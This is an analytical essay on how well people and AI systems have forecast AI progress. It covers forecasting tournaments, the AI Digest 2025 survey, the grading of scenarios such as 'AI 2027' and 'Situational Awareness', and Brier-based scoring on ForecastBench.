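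The choice of formula seems to matter most for early forecasts. On the 13 AI questions that had been open for at least a year, the crowd's median a year before resolution scored 0.254, no better than saying 50% each time, while the weighted forecast scored 0.107. Thirteen questions is a small sample, but the Good Judgment Project's results are consistent with this.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned a separate tournament with prizes. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved. He used a logarithmic score on which higher is better and a forecast spread evenly over the allowed range gets zero. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. As with the Brier scores, this may mean that forecasters are worse at predicting AI or that the AI questions are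 harder, and nobody has tested the two explanations separately. The tournament forecasts were no more accurate when a question had more forecasters or was closer to resolving.

Prieto found no overall bias, but only because opposite errors cancelled. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers published. He doubted that all of these measured AI progress. The computing questions, for instance, were mostly about supercomputers used for numerical simulations, some without any of the graphics chips that AI needs. Most of the forecasting questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT.

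Dillon found that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI, while Steinhardt found that forecasters underestimated it. Both conclusions were fair, and they probably differed because the questions were of different kinds. Dillon's yes-or-no questions had a median length of 77 days. Few specific developments happen in that time, so forecasters who expected steady news lost points. Steinhardt asked for the highest score anyone would reach in a year on benchmarks that many laboratories were trying to beat.

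### What 421 people expected of 2025

The most detailed recent record comes from a survey by AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI. Around the end of 2024, respondents predicted how far AI would get by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
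|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
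| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two benchmarks have two starting values because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code the AI receives and 1 is a standard set by human experts.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly a coincidence. According to Epoch AI, the median of the forecasts made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made after it was about 10% too high. Pooling the two groups gave a number in between that happened to be right. The starting value of 24% was also inflated. It came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while Epoch AI, whose tests decided the result, never measured more than about 18.7% for that model. The record on Epoch AI's tests therefore rose by 22 points during the year, while a person who started from 24%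 and forecast 40% expected a rise of only 16.

The other benchmark results are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems, and newer, untested models might have scored higher. Some respondents forecast more than 1.82, which is above the theoretical maximum. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast year.

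Among the benchmarks, respondents' forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, where they were too low. Some respondents described the tasks as very hard but didn't extend the existing trend. Others reasonably expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but the companies published them anyway. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Respondents argued that benchmark scores usually climb quickly once they reach the middle of the range, and that companies work hard on this benchmark because they advertise their results. Epoch AI thought these were good arguments and was puzzled that the record stopped at 80.9%, since 87% of the problems could be solved by at least one of the models it had tested.

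Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own official risk ratings. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give someone with only basic training real help towards making such a weapon. All three ratings went up, giving the medians an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could resolve that question. The outcomes depended on what OpenAI decided to announce, so forecasters had to predict the company's behaviour as well as its technology.

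### Why the revenue forecasts were so low

Epoch AI found the low revenue forecasts the survey's most striking result, because the respondents were probably more optimistic about AI than almost any other group and still expected only about half the actual figure. One suspected cause was confusion over "annualised" revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a company that grows through the year, this is much higher than the year's total. But of the 33 people who explained their forecasts, only two had clearly used the yearly total, while nine had used the annualised figure.

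The outdated starting value contributed more to the error. The organisers' $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but by December the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. Applying that factor to the correct starting value gives about $22 billion, which closes 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest is forecasting error, since revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8. Starting values in forecasting questions should be checked carefully because most people apply a growth factor to the number they are given.

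Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, reviewed her survey entry on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had predicted about $17 billion for the companies' annualised revenue. She first blamed her misreading of "annualised", since their total revenue for the year did come close to $17 billion, but then realised that she had just tripled the organisers' number. She also overestimated public concern and progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast a week before o3 was announced. The common view is that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be, but she had made the opposite mistakes. She says she bombed the revenue question, but she still placed third in the survey because nearly everyone else did badly on it too.

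### Calibration, and who took part

The medians in the table don't show how well respondents judged their own uncertainty. A median of 60% for OSWorld could come from people who would be very surprised by 73% or from people who thought anything from 30% to 90% was possible. For each question, between 111 and 149 respondents also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the result.

| Question | Share of 80% ranges that contained the result |
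|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

About 77% of all the ranges contained the actual result. That score looks excellent but rests on only seven results. Everyone's range for a question is checked against the same result, so one surprising result on Cybench can make a hundred people wrong at once. The people who gave ranges were also a minority who volunteered for extra work, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

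The respondents were self-selected, mostly after seeing AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. About three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, twelve years before the 50% date in AI Impacts' latest survey. The AI Digest results therefore come from a group that already expected fast AI progress, and they cover a year when progress was fast.

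Even so, expecting HLMI soon didn't help people forecast benchmarks. Those who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, compared with 0.059 for those who expected it later. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the actual results didn't favor either group much. Epoch AI also points out that someone who thinks benchmarks measure little of what HLMI would need can expect rapid benchmark gains and still expect HLMI late.

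AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2030 were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. The same argument applies equally to forecasters who gave later dates, so it supports neither 2030 nor the later dates.

### Did forecasters learn, or did the questions get easier?

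The average error fell by only 3.4 percentage points, from 13.5 for Hypermind's 2022 forecasts on their four benchmarks to 10.1 for the AI Digest medians on the four benchmarks that use percentages. MATH accounts for the whole improvement. Without it, Hypermind's average error was 5.5 points.

The scores AI Digest asked people to predict for 2025 changed a lot. A forecast of no change, even starting from o3's scores, would have been wrong by about 30 points on average, three times the median forecaster's error. Individual forecasters in the XPT, by contrast, couldn't beat a no-change rule. AI Digest had picked benchmarks that were likely to change, which made the rule easy to beat, so the comparison doesn't show that its respondents were more skilled.

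Forecasters came to expect larger gains, but still underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld. In 2021 they expected the record on MATH to rise by about six points in ten months. At the end of 2024 they expected gains of 27 points on Cybench and about 35 on OSWorld in a year, and both records rose by almost 50. They had no new o3 scores to guide them on these two benchmarks. Benchmarks with new o3 scores were easier to forecast, because much of the year's unexpected progress had already happened while the survey was open.

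Different people took part each time, so the change might reflect who participated rather than what anyone learned. Steinhardt is the clearest example of learning, since he was surprised in 2022, changed his expectations and was about right in 2023. But he is one person, and the two benchmarks were closely related. Hypermind's forecasters had seen the same surprise and underestimated MMLU again. Some forecasters have probably learned how fast benchmark scores can rise, but there is little sign yet that they can predict revenue or public opinion better than before.

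### Early returns for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again, with a closing date of 25 January 2026. Forecasters have already begun to grade their own predictions for the year. Cotra's median forecast for the three companies' combined revenue in December 2026 is $110 billion, with a 60% range of $60 billion to $300 billion, perhaps so wide because of last year's miss. She also expected the longest time horizon, as METR measures it at a 50% success rate, to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought this was clearly too low.

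In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra graded ten other forecasts in mid-August, with help from two AI models. She had given five easier tasks about an 80% chance of being possible for AI by the end of December, and five harder ones about 20%. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks when it finished a Pokémon game and earned a perfect score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. A third, making a simple two-hour visual novel, probably counted too. She was unsure whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and found no four-minute film that met her standard. AI had not clearly done any of the harder tasks. It had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, which she thought met the spirit of her forecast about publishing in a top journal, but others doubted that AI could write the paper.

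Cotra had the impression that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The gap seems smaller when the results are compared with her own probabilities. If each task had a constant monthly chance of being achieved, about three of the easier tasks and fewer than one of the harder ones should have been done by mid-August. That is close to what she found, except in mathematics, where she was plainly too cautious.

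The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reported that AI coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than the project's forecasters had expected.

The new survey's question on "uplift", or how much faster people work with AI, may be difficult to settle. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several estimates for programming. A METR study found that AI made people 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR considered this too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 times in an internal survey in April 2026. One of the project's forecasters chose an estimate of 2 times. A respondent who predicted that uplift would double during the year could be right by one of these measures and wrong by another.

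## Scenarios and prediction lists graded afterwards

Tournament and contest organisers write their questions before anyone answers them, whereas a scenario is a story about the coming years that someone else has to turn into questions later. Several AI scenarios are now old enough to grade, as are lists of predictions that their authors have published year after year.

### Cutting a story into claims

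One sentence in Daniel Kokotajlo's scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) describes the largest AI models of 2023 as having about half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), costing hundreds of millions of dollars, taking a year to train and using up a significant share of Nvidia's chips. A grader can treat this as one claim or as four. If three of the parts are right, the grader would record either one "partly correct" claim or three correct claims and one incorrect one.

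The claims in a story also depend on one another. In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI propaganda becomes much more powerful, people sort themselves into partisan bubbles, and by 2026 American liberals and conservatives use separate sets of internet technology. If the first step doesn't happen, the others probably won't either, so a grader who counts three claims may record three misses for one mistake. Likewise, a writer who correctly judged in 2021 that language models would keep improving could be credited with separate hits for chatbots, revenue and investment. Thirty-five claims with an average correlation of 0.3 provide about as much evidence as three independent ones.

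Scenario writers rarely give probabilities for their claims, and they don't expect the whole story to come true. If a scenario made 35 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance of all of them coming true would be about 1 in 2,500. A wrong detail therefore doesn't refute a scenario. But without probabilities, readers can't tell which details the writer was sure of and which were added only to fill out the story.

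Kokotajlo worked forward a year at a time, asking what would most plausibly follow from the year he had just described. In *Asterisk* magazine's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he says this method complements rather than replaces ordinary forecasting. Writing out each step can show that an absurd-sounding future is coherent, or that a sensible-sounding one has a gap in its logic.

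### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo, who now heads the AI Futures Project, published his scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims about the first three years of the scenario.

| Verdict | Claims about 2022 | Claims about 2023 | Claims about 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
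| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Claims graded | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The post's totals line lists 8 partly correct claims and 6 wrong ones, which doesn't match its yearly rows. A reader who noticed this concluded that there must be 37 claims, but the rows add up to 35. The post also reports an average score of 1.43, with 2 points for a correct claim and 1 for a partly correct one, but the table works out at 1.34. These errors hardly change the result. Just over half the claims were right, and the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024.

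The grader used the scale that Arb had applied to Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and reports an average of 0.82 for Asimov. The grader calls the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with a few quick searches. The grader also changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, who had not checked them all carefully, so the grading wasn't entirely independent.

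Even choosing the claims took a lot of judgement. The grader turned the phrase "The hype is building" into a prediction for 2022, but overlooked a forecast that the chatbot market would grow by more than 30% a year, even though it contained the word "predict". OpenAI's o3-mini model found that forecast, but missed whole passages and invented a date for a claim about Taiwan. When o3-mini graded claims without web access, its scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2.

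Two people who knew the subject well could also reach opposite verdicts on the same prediction, in one case because the word "substantially" was open to interpretation. In Kokotajlo's scenario for 2024, nobody trains a substantially bigger model than the year before. The 2025 grader listed this among the most impressive predictions. In the *Asterisk* interview, Clara Collier counted it among the things that didn't happen, because companies did train some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed with her.

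Kokotajlo was otherwise pleased with his record. He had expected developers to train language models to write "notes to self" before answering, and then to combine several models into what he called "bureaucracies", in which one model assigns work and another reviews it. Developers now do both, under the names "chain of thought" and "agents". He also predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. He thinks he slightly underestimated how widely people would use AI, since he predicted that hundreds of millions would be talking to chatbots by 2026 and believes that billions do.

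He was wrong about propaganda and about how fast the industry would build new chip factories. He also expected developers to produce AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He says he could have seen from a rough calculation that video games were an unlikely feature for AI assistants, because processing the images costs a lot and would bring in little revenue.

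On propaganda, Kokotajlo could have stretched his prediction of a partisan split to fit Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, but he declined to because many left-wing users stayed. He also said the amount of AI propaganda might match his prediction exactly without anyone noticing, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. If that data is unavailable, a grader shouldn't mark the claim right or wrong.

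### What insiders expected in 2021

Collier found the record "frighteningly accurate" and asked Kokotajlo how much it should make her trust his later predictions. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. The answer depends partly on what other well-informed people would have predicted in 2021. Kokotajlo recalls that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic told him at the time that the scenario seemed about right. If they already expected the same things, the scenario's accuracy is evidence that a small group understood where AI was heading, but not that Kokotajlo predicted better than the others in that group.

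He has replied that the best way to make unusually good predictions is to look at the right things while nobody else is looking, then extrapolate in a fairly basic way. That is a skill, but it gives less of an advantage once thousands of people are watching the same trends.

To allow for what people already knew, the grader rated each claim's difficulty on Arb's five-point scale, where 2 means expert consensus. Every claim that turned out wrong was rated 3 or higher, so Kokotajlo didn't fail on anything that experts agreed about. But the ratings are one person's impression, in 2025, of what experts thought in 2021, and nobody surveyed those experts at the time. Steinhardt's contest opened the same month Kokotajlo published his predictions, but its forecasters predicted four benchmark scores, so their answers don't show what they would have said about chatbots, chips or propaganda.

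### The pace of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then develops superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) during 2027. It contains more numbers than the earlier scenario, so Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade it by pace. Their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates how fast each quantity moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast.

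SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing faults in real software, shows how this works. The record stood at 72% when the story began, and the authors expected 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. The simplest way to work out the pace is to divide the actual gain by the predicted one:

pace = (74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) = 2.5 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.19

Points are harder to gain near the top of a benchmark, so one could instead measure progress in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of solved to unsolved problems. That gives 0.16, so the choice of measure makes little difference here. The benchmark's quality may matter more, since OpenAI has said that some of the problems have flawed tests and that models had seen some of the solutions in training.

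| Measure | In *AI 2027* | By the end of 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% in mid-2025 | Far behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Behind |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Two versions of the forecast | Measured by METR | 1.04 or 0.66 |
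| Speed-up of AI research by AI | A steady rise during 2025 | About the level the authors had assumed for early 2025 | Far behind |
| Computing power | Continued growth | Mostly on schedule, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on schedule |

The time horizon forecast has two grades because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as a central run of the authors' model had implied. An outside judge would probably have graded the forecast against the graph, since that is what readers saw.

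The authors averaged the measures by category, got between 58% and 66%, and used a figure of roughly 65% to adjust the story's dates. The story takes 21 months to go from April 2025 to the start of 2027, when OpenBrain is about to automate its coding. At 65% of that pace, the same progress would take about 32 months (21 ÷ 0.65) and end in late 2027. The end of the story would move to mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

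### From 65% to 75%

Averaging the same 15 predictions individually, instead of by category, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less informative than direct measures of what AI can do. Their reason is sensible, and using categories makes their scenario look worse. But the choice makes a large difference, since the first 21 months of the scenario would take 36 months at 58% of its pace and 25 months at 84%.

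If the seven computing predictions averaged exactly 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53% to produce the mean of 75%. The mean would then describe neither group, because companies would be building data centres on schedule while the other predicted developments happened at about half the predicted pace.

Averages within a category can also mislead. According to Lifland, the 80% for company finances combines valuation, at 44% of the predicted pace, with revenue, which must therefore have been at about 116%. Revenue is more relevant to whether customers find AI useful, while valuation reflects investors' expectations.

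One outside critic argued that the most important measure was the speed-up of AI research, which had a pace of only 17%, because it drives everything that happens in the scenario's version of 2027. Kokotajlo replied that the 17% was misleadingly low, because he and his colleagues now think they set the starting value too high. They wrote the scenario before METR published its first experiment on the subject, in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them.

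An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the forecasters assumed that AI made research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and expected 1.6 times by the end of the year. They now think the true values were 1.1 and 1.35. Progress was 0.05 of the expected 0.3, or 17%, if measured from the original starting value, and 0.25 of 0.3, or 83%, if measured from the corrected one. Both calculations are fair, but the first measures how far events were behind the scenario, and the second measures how quickly they were moving.

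The authors graded the scenario again in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method, and Kokotajlo uses 75%. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up, because the authors had dropped some old items, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. Removing a result as low as SWE-bench's would raise an average even if nothing else had changed.

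Their largest error in the new grading was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen in the survey they had chosen to measure it. They felt that AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. A reader answered that people who follow AI closely mostly meet others who do, which is a good reason to trust the survey over their impression. Kokotajlo agreed that outsiders should trust the survey. He also passed on a suggestion to leave public attention out because it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. That makes sense for estimating when AI will reach some level, but public attention was one of the scenario's predictions, and dropping it after it failed would make the scenario look more accurate than it was.

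### Grading one's own prose

The authors also judged most of the story's descriptive passages to be on schedule, but gave no count of hits and misses. The descriptions of AI agents for everyday tasks struggling to find users, and of coding agents beginning to change programmers' work, both seem right. The authors admitted that their description of how companies train models to follow a written set of rules was already true when they published it. In the story, the fictional company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the authors estimated the real leader's advantage at zero to two months.

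Some other verdicts were generous. The authors cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's decisions to raise their official risk ratings as evidence that AI could help terrorists design biological weapons. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog objected that these decisions were precautionary. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for stricter protection. The studies behind such decisions concerned novices, and there was much less evidence about laboratory work or help for experts.

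Another commenter noted that, judging by the published graph, Agent-1 (the AI model that OpenBrain finishes training in late 2025) should manage tasks that take a person between a week and a month, which no real model could do at the time. Yet the authors marked several sentences about Agent-1 as mostly correct. Both judgements can be defended, because real models did resemble Agent-1 in other ways, but a grader who checks a story sentence by sentence can overlook how capable the AI in it is supposed to be.

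A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can check the passages about whether a model is truly "aligned" (has the goals its developers intended) the way they can check a benchmark score. Self-grading has one advantage here, because the forecasters know what they meant, but they should have written it down beforehand.

### Different verdicts on "Situational Awareness"

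In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He called AGI, meaning models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He also expected enormous data centres and a race between the United States and China. At least three people have graded the essay, and they often disagree with one another or with their readers.

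The graders mostly agree on the easily measured claims. A review after one year found that computing power and efficiency had grown roughly as Aschenbrenner predicted, although individual models were above or below his trend line by a factor of up to about three. A scorecard after two years rated three of eight claims as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. Investment in AI had exceeded his projections.

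The claim marked wrong was that open AI models, which anyone can download, would fade while American companies kept their methods secret. The scorecard's author put open models only three to six months behind the best closed ones. A reader replied that open models were far behind and that investors were clearly betting on the closed companies. The author then conceded that "open models will fade" and "closed companies will keep a lasting advantage" are different claims, and that someone could call the first wrong and the second undecided. The scorecard specifies in advance that the claim's status will return to "open" if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two consecutive generations of models.

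Aschenbrenner had sketched annualised AI revenue of $100 billion by mid-2026. In March 2026, a grader who had delegated most of the analysis to Anthropic's Claude called this Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because the highest estimate of actual revenue was $60 billion. A reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two was not bad, especially as it wasn't yet April, and the grader softened the wording.

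The reader was right to mention the date, because revenue was growing quickly. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years. That is a factor of 1.8 every three months, enough to turn $60 billion into $107 billion. But the scorecard from the two-year mark used lower figures from the spring, about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19–20 billion for Anthropic, and put revenue well behind the forecast. Even if both companies grew tenfold a year for the next three months, their total would reach only about $80 billion.

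In the March grading, the grader at first gave little space to the race with China. A reader pointed out that the race was the essay's central argument. This reader saw no sign of one, since Chinese laboratories were mostly copying American models. Another reader thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, which counted somewhat in Aschenbrenner's favour, but agreed that the Chinese government wasn't making an all-out push. The grader then added a section on it. Data centres and benchmarks are easier to grade than the behaviour of governments, so a scorecard can fill up with claims that matter less to the argument.

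### Yearly lists of predictions

Yearly prediction lists avoid some of these problems because each prediction stands alone and has a deadline. Since 2018, the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has ended with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months. The report grades them a year later, gives a reason for each verdict and leaves the original wording unchanged. Of 69 graded predictions, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

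The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong baseline because most of their predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. That would make 48% impressive, but they give no probabilities, so nobody can check how unlikely the events seemed at the time. A prediction counts as partial when it gets the direction right but fails a specific condition. Someone who had bet at even odds against every prediction as worded would therefore have won 36 of 69 bets, or 52%, and made a small profit.

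Counting half points, the authors scored 75% on their predictions up to 2024 about what companies would do. They scored 38% on geopolitics and 38% on investment, with only four predictions in each of those categories. The authors think their most common fault is timing. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were a main target of American export controls. They have kept the original verdict, which is right for a forecast with a one-year deadline, although a reader interested in foresight might still give them some credit.

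The 2025 list had the worst record for full hits, with two hits, five partial results and three misses. Counting each partial result as half a hit raises its score from 20% to 45%, so the score depends more than usual on how lenient the graders are. The open predictions for 2027 vary a lot in how specifically they are worded. One is that an American state will pass a law requiring businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' AI agents. Another appears in the State of AI Report's online list as just "AGI 2027", with no criteria for grading it.

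Jessica Taylor, who collects other people's predictions, judged 12 claims about 2025 in *2025 in AI predictions* (Taylor, 2025). Taylor and others had made the claims over the previous three years. One was correct, one was partly correct, and the other ten were false or mostly false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. For example, one person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, but the best model reached 37.2%. In the tenth, Taylor doubted that AI would handle simple word puzzles.

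This seems to contradict Todd, who found that nearly everyone had underestimated recent progress. Much of the difference comes from how each set of forecasts was gathered. Taylor calls the collection a convenience sample and warns that people who make striking claims about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. A person who thought 2025 would be unremarkable probably didn't post about it. The one correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, who expected limited progress. He said that no single system would solve more than four tasks on a list he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher.

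Only one of the 12 predictions came with a numerical probability, a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2025. Its Brier score is 0.36. The others received only a verdict, so a wrong prediction counts the same whether the forecaster was nearly certain or only speculating.

### Ten predictions with probabilities

Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 don't have this weakness. She gave five easier tasks a probability of about 80% and five harder ones about 20%, and said in her January post that she therefore expected to get about four out of five right in each group. Nobody can calculate the final score until the year ends, but we can already work out how informative it will be.

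Suppose a forecaster gives each of five easier tasks an 80% chance of being within AI's abilities by December, and each of five harder tasks a 20% chance. If she is perfectly calibrated, her expected Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 for both groups. If AI can do all five easier tasks, she will score 0.10 overall if it can also do one of the harder ones, and 0.22 if it can do three. If the harder tasks were independent and 20% were the right probability for each, AI would succeed at three or more only about 6% of the time, so that result would suggest that her probabilities for them were too low.

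Five predictions per group are too few to detect smaller errors. If the easier tasks really had only a 60% chance each, AI would still manage at least four of the five about a third of the time, and Cotra would look well calibrated. The ten tasks also come in pairs. An AI system that can make a ten-minute film good enough for a festival can almost certainly make a coherent four-minute one, and Cotra now thinks she set those two thresholds too close together.

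The judging needed some interpretation too. In the August grading on Planned Obsolescence, the two AI models that helped Cotra gave different answers about the child's birthday party. One answered that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and the other that it hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards the second answer but left the verdict as unclear. The August post also words one prediction differently. In January, AI had to match a top player at the video game *Slay the Spire 2*. In August, it had to match a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours", which is an easier standard. The change didn't affect the result, because AI had met neither standard, but it could have in a closer case.

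Cotra concedes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Even a perfect score would therefore be weaker evidence about messier work, such as running a project for months.

### How to grade the next scenario

When publishing a scenario, the writer could fix what will be graded by attaching a list of claims, each with a deadline, a probability and a way of checking it. The writer should also mark which claims depend on others. For example, the writer could give a 40% chance that AI propaganda becomes widespread by 2024, and a 50% chance that separate partisan internets follow if it does. If the propaganda didn't become widespread by then, the grader would record one failed forecast and leave the second ungraded. The writer would also have to name the survey or benchmark used for grading, and keep it even if it later seemed a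 poor choice.

Outside judges would remove the writer's temptation to interpret a word like "substantially" in their own favor. At least two people with no connection to the writer should grade the claims separately and publish their disagreements, because a claim that careful judges grade differently was probably too vague to count. The writer could still explain what a passage meant, but only before seeing the grades.

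It would also help to give the same list to other forecasters in the week the scenario appears, without showing them the writer's answers. A few dozen AI researchers answering Kokotajlo's list in August 2021 could have shown how unusual his expectations were. For *AI 2027*, the nearest substitute is the AI Digest survey, which closed a few months before the scenario came out. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the survey's respondents also expected too high a score on SWE-bench Verified. On revenue, *AI 2027* came within about 10% of OpenAI's actual figure, while the survey's median was much further from its own target. This counts in favour of *AI 2027*, though it was written later and the survey had started from an outdated figure.

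## AI systems as forecasters

Researchers can score AI models' forecasts on the same questions as people's. In 2023 Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in a Metaculus tournament alongside 843 people. GPT-4 was much less accurate than the crowd's median forecast, and the difference was statistically significant. The researchers couldn't distinguish its accuracy from that of answering 50% to every question, though one tournament has too few questions to rule out a little skill. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were roughly level with very good human forecasters, at least on questions that resolve within months. How much this shows about the systems' forecasting skill depends partly on what information they had access to when they made their forecasts.

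### Questions nobody can look up

A language model is trained on text written up to some cutoff date, and that text may include the outcome of any earlier event. Testing the model on later events only partly solves this problem, because developers can misjudge the cutoff and later training can add newer facts. A model that searches the web may also find the outcome in an article updated after the event.

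Even small leaks of information about the answers can erase an AI system's measured lead over human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* describes an AI system with a Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) of 0.108 on past questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. If leaks had given it perfect answers to 3% of the questions, it would have scored about 0.111 without the leaks, the same as the superforecasters.

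*ForecastBench*, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, avoids this by using only questions that have no known answer when the forecasts are due. Half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. A program generates the other half from data series, for example by asking whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. These "dataset questions" have up to eight deadlines, from a week to ten years ahead. The institute releases new questions every two weeks, and AI teams get them only 24 hours before the forecasts are due.

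For comparison, the institute put 200 of the first questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, and took each group's median answer. The superforecasters clearly beat the best model. The leading models were only about as accurate as the public, even when given news articles and market prices.

### The Brier Index

Few readers can tell whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, therefore introduced a rescaled version, now the main measure on ForecastBench:

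Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

| Forecaster | Brier score | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Certain and right every time | 0 | 100% |
| Superforecasters, early 2026 | 0.086 | 70.6% |
| Best AI models, early 2026 | 0.103 | 67.9% |
| Always says 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Certain and wrong every time | 1 | 0% |

Subtracting the index from 1 and squaring the result reverses the conversion. The superforecasters' 70.6% becomes 0.294², or about 0.086, and the models' 67.9% becomes 0.321², or about 0.103. The index isn't the share of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who gives a 51% probability to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, but has an index of only 51%.

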